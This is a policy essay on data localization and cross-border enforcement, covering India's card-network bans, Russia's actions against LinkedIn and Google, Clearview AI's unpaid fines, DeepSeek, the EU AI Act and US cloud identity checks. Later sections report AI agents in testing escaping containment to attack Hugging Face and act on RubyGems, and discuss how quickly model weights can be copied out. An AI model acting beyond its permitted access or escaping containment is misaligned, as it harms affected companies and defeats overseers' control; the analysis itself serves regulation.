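Requests for evidence held abroad are slow, so some governments legally require companies to store or process certain data inside the country, a requirement called data localization. Russia has imposed it since 2015 on businesses that handle its citizens' personal data, and India's central bank has imposed it on payment companies since 2018.

A data localization rule can give a state power over a company in three ways. Officials may get access to the data, since they can take an order to a local data center without another country's help. Governments usually justify localization by this need for access. A company that sets up locally also brings staff whom the state can prosecute and bank accounts it can seize. And if the company refuses to comply, the state can shut it out of the market, even if all its servers are abroad.

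### India's order on payment data

On April 6, 2018, the Reserve Bank of India told payment companies to store all their payment data "in a system only in India" within six months. The stated purpose of the order, *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), was "unfettered supervisory access." Companies had to report compliance by October 15 and submit a board-approved audit by the end of the year. For cross-border payments, they could also store data on the foreign part abroad.

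The Reserve Bank of India later published answers to companies' questions about *Storage of Payment System Data* under the same title. The answers let companies process Indian payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Companies need the bank's approval to share the data with a foreign regulator.

Mastercard said that it had been storing new Indian transactions at its technology center in Pune since October 6, 2018, according to The Wire. Porush Singh, the head of its South Asian business, said that none of the more than 200 other countries where Mastercard operated had asked it to delete copies held abroad, and warned that doing so could weaken security over time. Inc42's *Mastercard Begins To Delete Indian Users Data From Global Servers* later reported that the company had started deleting them anyway.

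This did not satisfy the regulator. In April 2021, the Reserve Bank of India announced that American Express and Diners Club could not take on new Indian customers (*RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*, 2021). In July, it did the same to Mastercard, which it said had had "adequate opportunities" to comply (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). Existing cardholders could keep using their cards.

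| Company | Ban took effect | Ban lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | May 1, 2021 | November 9, 2021 | Just over 6 months |
| Mastercard | July 22, 2021 | June 16, 2022 | Almost 11 months |
| American Express | May 1, 2021 | August 24, 2022 | Almost 16 months |

All three companies gave in, and the Reserve Bank of India cited "satisfactory compliance" when it lifted its restrictions on Diners Club International (Reserve Bank of India, 2021), Mastercard (Reserve Bank of India, 2022) and American Express (Reserve Bank of India, 2022).

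The bans were well designed because they cost the companies more with every month of lost growth but caused cardholders little trouble, and because the bank could lift them in a day. The Wire (2022) describes India as a key growth market for Mastercard, which had invested $2 billion there.

The bank's power had little to do with where the servers were, though. It imposed the bans under a 2007 law on payment systems, which requires anyone running a card network in India to have the bank's authorization. It could have used the same law to demand access to records in Singapore or New York. If Mastercard's account is right, officials could already inspect a copy of the newer data in Pune, and the dispute was mostly about whether the data had to be stored only in India. The bank did not explain in its announcement what Mastercard had failed to do.

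### Russia blocks LinkedIn

Russia's data storage law, Federal Law 242-FZ, dates from July 21, 2014 and took effect on September 1, 2015, according to Gowling WLG. It requires businesses to store Russian users' personal data on servers in Russia and tell the regulator, Roskomnadzor, where those servers are (ZwillGen, *Russia Steps Up Enforcement of Data-Localization Law*, 2016). Suvorova (2016) writes in *Russia Turns the Switch off on LinkedIn* that many people had thought the law was unenforceable.

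Roskomnadzor tested Russia's data localization law on LinkedIn, an American company with no office in Russia. A Moscow court ruled against LinkedIn on August 4, 2016, at a hearing its representatives did not attend, Hogan Lovells reported. On appeal, LinkedIn's lawyer argued that Roskomnadzor had pursued the wrong company, because an Irish subsidiary handled the data of users outside the United States, according to TASS's *Russia upholds ban on LinkedIn* (2016). The appeal failed on November 10.

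A week later, Roskomnadzor added LinkedIn to a register of offenders and ordered Russian telecommunications companies to block it (Elterman, *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*). LinkedIn had more than 6 million users in the country and was the first major social network that Russia blocked (Tsvetkova and Osborn, 2016, *Russia starts blocking LinkedIn website after court ruling*). The regulator could block LinkedIn whether or not LinkedIn had staff or property in Russia, because it could give orders to the companies that carried LinkedIn's traffic.

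The block did not make LinkedIn move its data, and the authorities never gained access to it. The block may have been aimed partly at other companies. Suvorova reports that many observers thought Roskomnadzor had singled out LinkedIn to strengthen its position in negotiations. If so, LinkedIn was a low-risk target, since Russians could do without it more easily than without Google.

Some evidence suggests that threatening to block a service worked better than blocking it. Roskomnadzor said in 2016 that Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had already taken steps to move personal data to Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data* (2016). This was the regulator's own claim, and in Google's case it is hard to reconcile with later events.

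### Russia fines Google and seizes its money

In July 2021, a Moscow court fined Google 3 million roubles (then about $41,000) for not storing Russians' data in Russia, the company's first fine for this offence. TRT World's *Russia fines Google $164,000 for not storing user data locally* reports that a court fined it 15 million roubles in November 2023 for repeated refusal. The 2023 fine equalled about 17 seconds of that year's revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

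The large sums came from a censorship dispute. In December 2021, a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles, roughly $100 million, for failing to remove banned content, and Google missed the March 2022 deadline to pay, according to The Moscow Times (2022). A court froze the main bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary that month, Data Center Dynamics reported. Bailiffs seized 7.7 billion roubles, according to Silicon UK's *Google Russia Declared Bankrupt After Bank Account Seizure*.

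Google responded to the seizure by moving most of its remaining employees out of Russia, many of them to Dubai. In May 2022 it announced that its Russian subsidiary would file for bankruptcy because it could no longer pay staff or suppliers. Meyer (2022) reported in *Google just declared bankruptcy in Russia* that Google continued to offer its free services to Russians. The seizure was not its only reason to leave, since it had already suspended advertising there after the invasion of Ukraine.

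By October 2026, Google's Russian subsidiary had paid 16.8 billion roubles (about $200 million) in fines imposed on the American company, Google LLC, according to the business daily Коммерсантъ's *Российский «Гугл» выплатил 16,8 млрд рублей штрафов за Google* (2026). But once the money and the employees were gone, a Russian court had little left in the country to threaten Google with. The 2023 fine for refusing to localize data came after the withdrawal.

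The bankrupt subsidiary has since become a means of pursuing Google elsewhere. A Moscow court invalidated the subsidiary's payments to Google Ireland from April 2018 to March 2022 and ordered the Irish company to return 160 billion roubles, including more than 58 billion in interest. In November 2026, the court also ordered Carlo D'Asaro Biondo, the subsidiary's former director, to pay the subsidiary about 160.3 billion roubles in damages, according to CNews' *Экс-главу российского Google оштрафовали на 160 миллиардов* (2026).

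On November 25, a French bailiff delivered notice of a €1.9 billion provisional seizure to Google France. The seizure covers money that Google France may owe Google Ireland and does not freeze Google's bank accounts, the Russian subsidiary's lawyer said in Коммерсантъ's *Во Франции арестовали активы Google на €1,9 млрд по иску российской «дочки»* (2026). Nobody has collected any money yet, and doing so would take separate court proceedings, according to CNews' *Франция арестовала активы Google на 1,9 млрд евро по иску российской компании* (2026). French judges may well refuse to enforce the Russian ruling, but if they enforce it, a company could be pursued through its former subsidiary long after leaving a country.

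### Which of the three produced compliance?

The threat of exclusion has the best record of getting companies to comply. India's partial bans got three large companies to comply, while Russia's complete block of LinkedIn achieved nothing directly. The difference probably has much to do with what each company stood to lose. India was a very important market for Mastercard, which could comply by deleting some files. LinkedIn had far less to gain from staying in Russia, and complying would have put its users' data within reach of the Russian security services.

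India could also still impose a harsher penalty. Each card company still had Indian customers and wanted more, and the central bank could have extended the ban to existing cardholders. Russia had no harsher penalty left to threaten after it had blocked LinkedIn completely.

A government can also put strong pressure on a company through its local staff. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed an app that allies of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had made to coordinate votes, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. But a company can move its employees out of the country, as Google later did.

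The state gains access to data once a company complies, but that access gives the company no reason to comply. None of the five companies seems to have yielded because its data was already in the country, though five is a small sample and the war in Ukraine makes Google's case unusual.

### Local storage does not keep foreign orders out

Governments also hope that localization will protect data from other states. On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). PPC Land reports that senators asked him whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled,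 we provide the data".

This follows from the CLOUD Act's control test. Mastercard could face a similar problem with its records in Pune if an American court demanded them and the Reserve Bank objected. Localizing data may only give a second government the power to demand it.

Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", services that are supposed to keep data under local control. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own European companies and staff, but Amazon owns it, so an American court might still order Amazon to obtain the data. Bleu, which the French companies Orange and Capgemini set up, runs Microsoft's software but does not belong to Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore have a much better argument that it does not control Bleu's data, although Bleu still needs Microsoft's software updates. France's SecNumCloud certification limits each non-European shareholder to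 24% of a provider and all of them together to 39%.

Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored files but is harder with an AI agent, because a model normally has to process a document unencrypted.

Sovereignty of this kind is expensive. The French Sénat reports that one of its committees found that large foreign cloud providers pose a risk because their home countries' laws reach abroad, but narrowed a bill on the subject partly because some local authorities would struggle with the cost and technical work. Leaving a foreign provider can also take years. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that a National Assembly inquiry called the decision to have Microsoft host France's health data platform a failure on every front and noted that the move away had only recently begun.

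### What could a state localize for an agent?

A state could apply a localization rule to an agent's user data, logs, compute or weights. Localizing user data, the option most like India's order, might protect the customers of a lawful shopping agent, but it would seldom reveal who was behind a criminal agent.

Logs would be more useful. If model hosts and compute providers had to store logs of their local customers' agents in the country, police could get them in days instead of waiting months for mutual legal assistance. A local copy would be enough, so the rule would not need to ban storage abroad, as India's does. It would still miss cases like the Medicare breach, where the logs were not customers' data.

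A state could also require agents that serve its residents to run on processors inside its borders. Officials could then switch off the machines directly, which they cannot do with a server abroad. But many countries have few processors suitable for advanced models, and the operator could still restart the agent abroad.

In the invented bank fraud, none of these rules would constrain the operator in country D in practice, because that operator is already breaking E's fraud law and has no license in E to lose. The rules would matter only if they applied to businesses that the operator depended on and that wanted to keep their customers in E.

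### Moving the weights takes minutes

Weights are the least promising thing to localize because they can be transferred quickly. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer that in a little over 13 minutes, or almost 27 minutes at two bytes per parameter. A 1-gigabit connection, which many homes have, could transfer the one-byte version in about two and a quarter hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but not by enough to matter.

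Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so an inspector who visited the data center the next day would still find them where the law required. India's rules let payment companies keep data abroad for up to 24 hours while they process it, and in that time a 10-gigabit link could carry 108 copies of the model.

A data center can slow the copying of model weights by limiting its outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to copy, which gives security staff a chance to notice a theft. But a developer that wants to move its own model can raise the limit, and if the weights are already public, the limit can't keep them in the country.

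Payment records are as easy to copy as model weights, but the card networks followed India's rule because they wanted to keep doing business there. A developer that valued a market might comply with a similar rule for its weights. But a state with that much influence could make more useful demands, such as access to logs or a way to shut an agent down. The EU's power to restrict models on its market, for instance, does not depend on where the weights are.

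### Costs and civil liberties

Businesses object that localization makes them duplicate equipment and rules out sensible backups. Freshfields noted that India's order made no provision for foreign storage of data about the Indian part of a transaction. A company can keep its backup in another Indian city, but in a small country one flood might destroy both copies. Mastercard's security objection is weaker than it looks, because the Reserve Bank allows processing abroad and a fraud check takes much less than a day. Small companies have the best case, because a startup that hosts models might stop serving the country, whereas Mastercard can afford a technology center in Pune.

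The civil-liberties objections are more serious. In its statement *Russia*, the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19 called on the authorities to reverse the LinkedIn decision and bring the law into line with human rights standards. The Next Web pointed out that police and intelligence agencies could force companies with data in Russia to hand over user information. An agent's logs could reveal more than a LinkedIn profile, since people give agents access to their email, calendars and bank accounts.

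Localization is easier to defend as a way to get criminal evidence than as protection from foreign surveillance. Most countries have no agreement like Australia's under the CLOUD Act, so without localization they would have to wait months for evidence about crimes against their own residents. Supporters also argue that data stored abroad is exposed to foreign governments, which was a reasonable worry after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. But Carniaux's testimony shows that moving the servers does not remove this exposure when the provider is American.

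A state could meet much of that need with a narrower rule requiring providers to keep a local record of which account ran an agent, when it ran and who paid, but not of what users wrote. The rule would be much safer if an independent court had to approve each request for the record, though a government could still use even this record against its critics, as it could a register of agents.

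## Clearview AI, DeepSeek and the EU AI Act

India could shut Mastercard out of a market the company wanted. European regulators have never had that leverage over Clearview AI, a New York facial recognition company that says it has no offices or customers in the EU. Its name and address are public, so nobody had to trace it. Regulators in five countries have fined it since 2022, but it has apparently paid nothing.

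DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, wanted users abroad, which gave regulators more leverage over it. But it had also published its weights, so this leverage did not extend to the copies other people had made.

### Clearview's fines

Clearview's software collects photos of faces from social media, news sites and other public web pages, and turns each face into a string of numbers. A police officer who uploads a photo of a stranger gets back other photos of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) explains that the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies outside the EU that process the data of people inside it, especially to monitor their behavior.

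| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 10, 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 13, 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 17, 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 13, 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | May 16, 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's privacy regulators coordinate, has published summaries of these decisions, most of which contain similar orders. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) reports that Italy banned further collection and ordered Clearview to erase its data on people in Italy and appoint a representative in the EU. The EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) reports that Greece also imposed a ban and ordered deletion.

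France gave Clearview two months to prove that it had complied, then added the second fine when it received no proof, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The Dutch regulator attached further penalties to its orders, which Fortune (2024) put at up to €5.1 million. Austria found violations in May 2023 and ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data and name a representative, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

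In April 2025, the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid nothing toward its fines and did not appear to have deleted Europeans' data. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) quotes a Greek official who never expected the money: "It's the strategy of name and shame."

### Did British law apply at all?

Of these countries, Clearview fought the case only in Britain. The company, whose clients are foreign police and security agencies, argued that the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, had no power to fine it. In October 2023 a tribunal agreed. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* describes a split ruling that placed Clearview's activities within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter.

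The Upper Tribunal reversed this on October 6, 2025. Its summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), gives "behavioural monitoring" a broad meaning. Software that passively collects, sorts and stores data about people can count as monitoring them even if no human is watching, and even if somebody else uses the data later. The law also applies to a company whose processing is related to monitoring by its customers. On this reading, British privacy law would apply to an AI agent that a foreign company uses to compile profiles of British residents.

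The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. Before it could do so, Clearview obtained permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on October 19–21, 2026. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, a charity that intervened in support of the Commissioner, answered that working for foreign governments does not give a private company their immunity. Rijo (2026) quotes the charity's argument that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself is monitoring people, in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

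All of this concerns jurisdiction to prescribe and to adjudicate. Even if the Commissioner wins at every stage and the fine is valid, Britain will still have to collect it from a company whose money is in the United States.

### Why nobody has collected

The Greek authorities sent their decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but no representative of Clearview came to receive it, according to an internal document that Solomon obtained. Italy tried its own consulate and got no reply, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that an Italian commissioner later said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially.

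Delivery would not have enabled authorities to collect the money. Greece's revenue authority told Solomon that it cannot easily collect such a fine from a company with no economic activity in Greece or the EU, because no agreement obliges other countries to enforce it. New York's and California's laws on foreign judgments exclude fines. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The Dutch fine has not been collected so far.

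Companies with an office in Europe may not pay quickly either. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and appeals can take years. But these companies do answer the regulator's letters, and they have Irish assets that the state can seize if they lose.

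Clearview also had a stronger reason to resist than the card networks in India, which could comply by deleting some files. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company could not tell from a photograph whether somebody was French, so it could not delete French people's data. This is partly an excuse, because Clearview told the Hamburg regulator that it had deleted certain data, so it can evidently remove some people. But removing everyone in Europe might well require it to rebuild the database, and ignoring Europe has done it very little harm.

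American courts have had more success in getting concessions from Clearview because the company is within their jurisdiction. In May 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gives the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, then worth roughly $50 million. Europeans got no share of that stake.

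### Pursuing managers and customers

Some European authorities and campaigners have looked for people who are easier to reach than the company. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, it said it was also investigating whether Clearview's owners could be personally liable (DutchNews, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Clearview €30.5m for database*, 2024). Solomon confirmed that the investigation covered the directors, but the regulator refused to release any documents.

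The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers on October 28, 2025. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to its fines, and Austria has done so for some violations. A criminal case would let prosecutors use procedures that work throughout the EU, including the European arrest warrant. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that executives could face jail. However, a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and extradition from the United States is unlikely because collecting public photographs is not generally a crime there. In practice, Clearview's managers might have to stop traveling to Europe, but that probably would not make them delete the database.

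Enforcement against Clearview's customers is more promising, because a European police force has a budget and a reputation to protect and can't leave the jurisdiction. The Dutch regulator warned organizations in the Netherlands that using Clearview is illegal and could bring heavy penalties. Sweden had already fined its national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service. If Mulcaire is right that Clearview has no EU customers, this approach has kept European police from using the service, which is as much as it can do. It has not removed any European faces from Clearview's database.

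### DeepSeek loses its place in the app stores

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and its chatbot app quickly became one of the most downloaded in the world. The app sent users' conversations to servers in China. Privacy regulators in three countries responded in different ways.

Italy's regulator, which had also fined Clearview, asked the two companies behind the DeepSeek app what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30, the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, at least at first. The companies later cooperated more with Italian officials. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek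 promised clearer warnings that its answers may be false.

South Korea obtained more from DeepSeek, which appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted the regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads from February 15, 2025. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed what users typed to a business affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending what users typed to that business and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. Like India's ban on new cardholders, the suspension did not affect existing users.

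In May 2025, Berlin's regulator, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China comply with EU law or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did neither. On June 27, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform that receives such a notice must promptly review the content and make a decision, but the notice is not a removal order. Neither Apple nor Google announced a removal that summer.

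Apple and Google are useful intermediaries for the same reason that Google was useful to the Canadian court in the Equustek case. They have offices and money in Europe, and removing an app is easy. The EU is now turning to them again over "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude pictures of real people. Its ban on these apps took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had by then begun to ask Google, Apple and Meta how people were getting such apps through their services.

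### What the regulators could not take back

DeepSeek had published R1's weights ten days before Italy's order, under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. It also published smaller models trained on R1's output, including some that run on a laptop. Within days, American cloud companies were offering R1 to their customers. None of the three regulators' measures affected these copies.

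This mattered less than it might seem for the regulators' aim of protecting users' data. A German business that runs R1 on its own machines sends no data to China, so the published weights offered a way to use the model without the privacy problem.

Removing an app from stores does much less to stop AI agents than to limit consumer use. An app store controls what people install on their phones. An agent's operator rents a server and either runs a copy of the model's weights there or buys access from a company that runs them. Neither requires an app. Removing DeepSeek from every app store in Europe would have inconvenienced many consumers but hardly any operators of agents.

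App stores may be of some use in enforcing the law against agents that run on phones, such as shopping assistants, because these tend to belong to businesses that want to stay in the store.

### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

Through its AI Act, the EU attempts to regulate AI companies that have no office in Europe. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks. The Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. An official explanation at the start of the Act limits this rule to output intended for use there, which should exempt companies whose output reaches Europe by accident.

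In the AI Act, the EU wrote the effects doctrine into statute. If the Act covered only companies established in the EU, a developer could avoid it by serving Europeans from abroad. But the GDPR has a similar reach, and Clearview still did not pay its fines under it.

The Act therefore also requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a model on the market. The representative must check that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keep copies for ten years and answer the Commission's questions. If the developer breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the Commission why. With such a representative, Greece would not have had to go through the consulate, but only if the company had complied. The GDPR already required Clearview to appoint a representative, and the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory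 Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists its failure to do so among the violations. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, observes that the lack of one still makes it harder for regulators to deliver documents to the company.

The Act also exempts developers of open-source models from appointing a representative if they publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free license, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

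R1 is probably exempt. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion parameters for each. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold, and the additional training that produced R1 would have had to triple the total to reach it. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with these rules.

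The exception makes sense for researchers and hobbyists who publish small models, but it complicates enforcement because it removes the European contact for some of the models that nobody can withdraw. A representative could not delete other people's copies, but could tell investigators how the model behaves and where the developer has distributed it.

### The Commission's new powers

The duties of general-purpose model developers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has since been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Office can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

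Developers that refuse can face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for uses that the Act bans outright, such as nudification, is 7% or €35 million. These fines are serious for a large developer with European customers, but losing the European market would probably be worse.

The information powers may be the most useful for cases like those in 2026. The Commission can ask a developer for records it needs to check compliance, even if there is no suspect or criminal offense. Those records could include the logs of an internal test, which Australia could not obtain through its CLOUD Act agreement and which the EU's own e-Evidence Regulation probably does not cover.

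The Commission has begun cautiously. Soares reports that it has sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking how they protect their models from security threats, whether they let independent outsiders test them, and how they monitor models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called information requests necessary but "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

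Staffing may be the tightest limit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, about one for each company that received a request. It could not repeat OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity at even one company, so it would have to rely on the company's own analysis and check samples.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

One of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research prototype. Soares reports that Google and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, in which models being tested reached real companies' systems. If the AI Act does not cover models before release, it misses some of the most serious cases so far.

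The Commission says it does cover them. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, that lifecycle starts with the main training run and ends when the developer retires the model.

Several legal scholars are less certain. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", based on placing something on the market and putting it into service. A developer has done neither with a prototype that has never left the company. Gori said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such a model.

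The Act's text partly supports both OpenAI and the Commission. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, which helps OpenAI. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI had planned to try the prototype on Hugging Face. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. This helps the Commission, because the requirement would have little purpose if it applied only from the day of release.

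The Commission probably has the stronger argument on the duty to manage risk and the weaker one on remedies, because it can hardly withdraw or recall a model from a market it never entered. It may not need to do so for the July attack. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, so the Commission could threaten to restrict its availability unless OpenAI improved containment of everything it tests. That would not help with an incident that involved only a prototype.

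Market restrictions can be ineffective even for released models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can respond that it has fixed the problem or moved on to another model. He suggested that regulators say which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access during tests until the developer has solved the safety problems. Such a rule would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if OpenAI had followed it properly.

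A victim seeking compensation faces a related difficulty. Gori noted that under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. Courts will have to decide how far that excuses a company whose poor containment let its agent escape.

### The report OpenAI did not file

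The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for these reports. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

OpenAI sent no report about its agents' May activity on RubyGems. Soares writes that the Act required a report and that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI sent none. OpenAI could dispute that a report was required. It has called the agents' tasks benign, and the Act counts an incident as "serious" only if it involves such things as grave harm to people or property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI might also say that it did not know about the incident in time, but it would then have to explain when it found out.

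It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for a failure that began before August 2026. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI knew about the incident and still had not reported it after that date.

The Commission's ignorance is more worrying. A reporting duty is supposed to end the dependence on outside researchers and polite emails seen in the RubyGems and Medicare cases. OpenAI, a well-known company with European customers, was subject to such a duty, yet the public still learned of its role from three researchers. The AI Office could uncover more such incidents through requests for information, but only if it knows roughly what to ask about.

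Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical staff. The RubyGems case fits his view fairly well.

### Agents whose operators stay away

Gardhouse and colleagues find that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act. But most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to those classed as high-risk, such as systems for use in courts or schools, and many agents are not. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that everyone's role is clear, which is often untrue of agents. They expect the split in enforcement responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office to slow any intervention.

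Suppose that country E in the invented bank fraud is an EU member. The agent's calls are output that its operator intended for people in the EU, so the Act applies to the operator in D. The operator may also have broken the Act's ban on deliberately deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. The fine could in theory reach €35 million, but E would be in the same position as Greece, and it also would not know whom to fine.

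The developer in A is known, and if it sells other products in Europe, the Commission can put real pressure on it. The Commission could get the developer to take down its official copy of the weights and build better safeguards into the next model, but neither step would affect the copy the operator downloaded long ago.

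## Customer checks at the businesses that rent out computing power

In the hypothetical bank fraud, the operator still needs processors to run the downloaded model and rents them from compute providers in countries B and C that never checked their customer's identity. If they had, the police in country E could have asked them for a name.

For decades, banks have had to check and record who their customers are, a duty known as customer identification. In January 2024, the US government proposed a similar duty for cloud companies.

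### The American proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency that mainly runs American export controls, set out the plan in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It was worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can obtain the hackers' details.

The duty to check customers would fall on American companies that rent out processing, storage or other basic computing on which customers run their own software, including free trials and small virtual servers that share one machine. It would not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, or foreign companies that own their servers and do not resell American services.

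Providers would collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the network addresses used to reach the account. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers only. If the customer was a company, the check would extend to any foreign individual who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25%. Providers could use documents or other methods, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

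Exempting Americans from verification would give foreign fraudsters a good reason to pose as Americans. The Bureau asked for comments on whether the required details would let providers tell Americans from foreigners. Under this proposal, an unchecked answer on a sign-up form might determine whether anybody verified the customer, much as one determined which country held the emails in the Microsoft case.

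Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and sell it on, would have to run identity checks to the same standard. The Bureau cannot easily inspect a reseller in another country, so it planned to work through the American provider. The provider would have to provide a copy of the reseller's procedures within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that the reseller was neglecting the checks or that customers were using its services for hacking, it would have to report any hacking, close the accounts involved and end its relationship with the reseller within 30 days.

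Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. They would report the customer's details and the existence of the training run. Resellers would send their reports through the American provider. The Bureau left the definition of a large model to a later rule, but the October 2023 presidential order behind this part of the plan used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

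A provider that broke the rules could face civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The Commerce Department could also restrict or ban accounts for a particular foreign person, or for all customers in a country that hackers used heavily. Before acting against a country, the department would consider whether the United States had a mutual legal assistance treaty with it and how well past requests for help had worked. If a government ignored such requests, its businesses might lose access to American cloud services.

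Some companies that commented on an earlier outline thought skilled hackers would get around any identity check. Others expected foreign customers to move to foreign providers. Both objections are plausible, but a check that stops only careless criminals can still be worth having.

### What came of it

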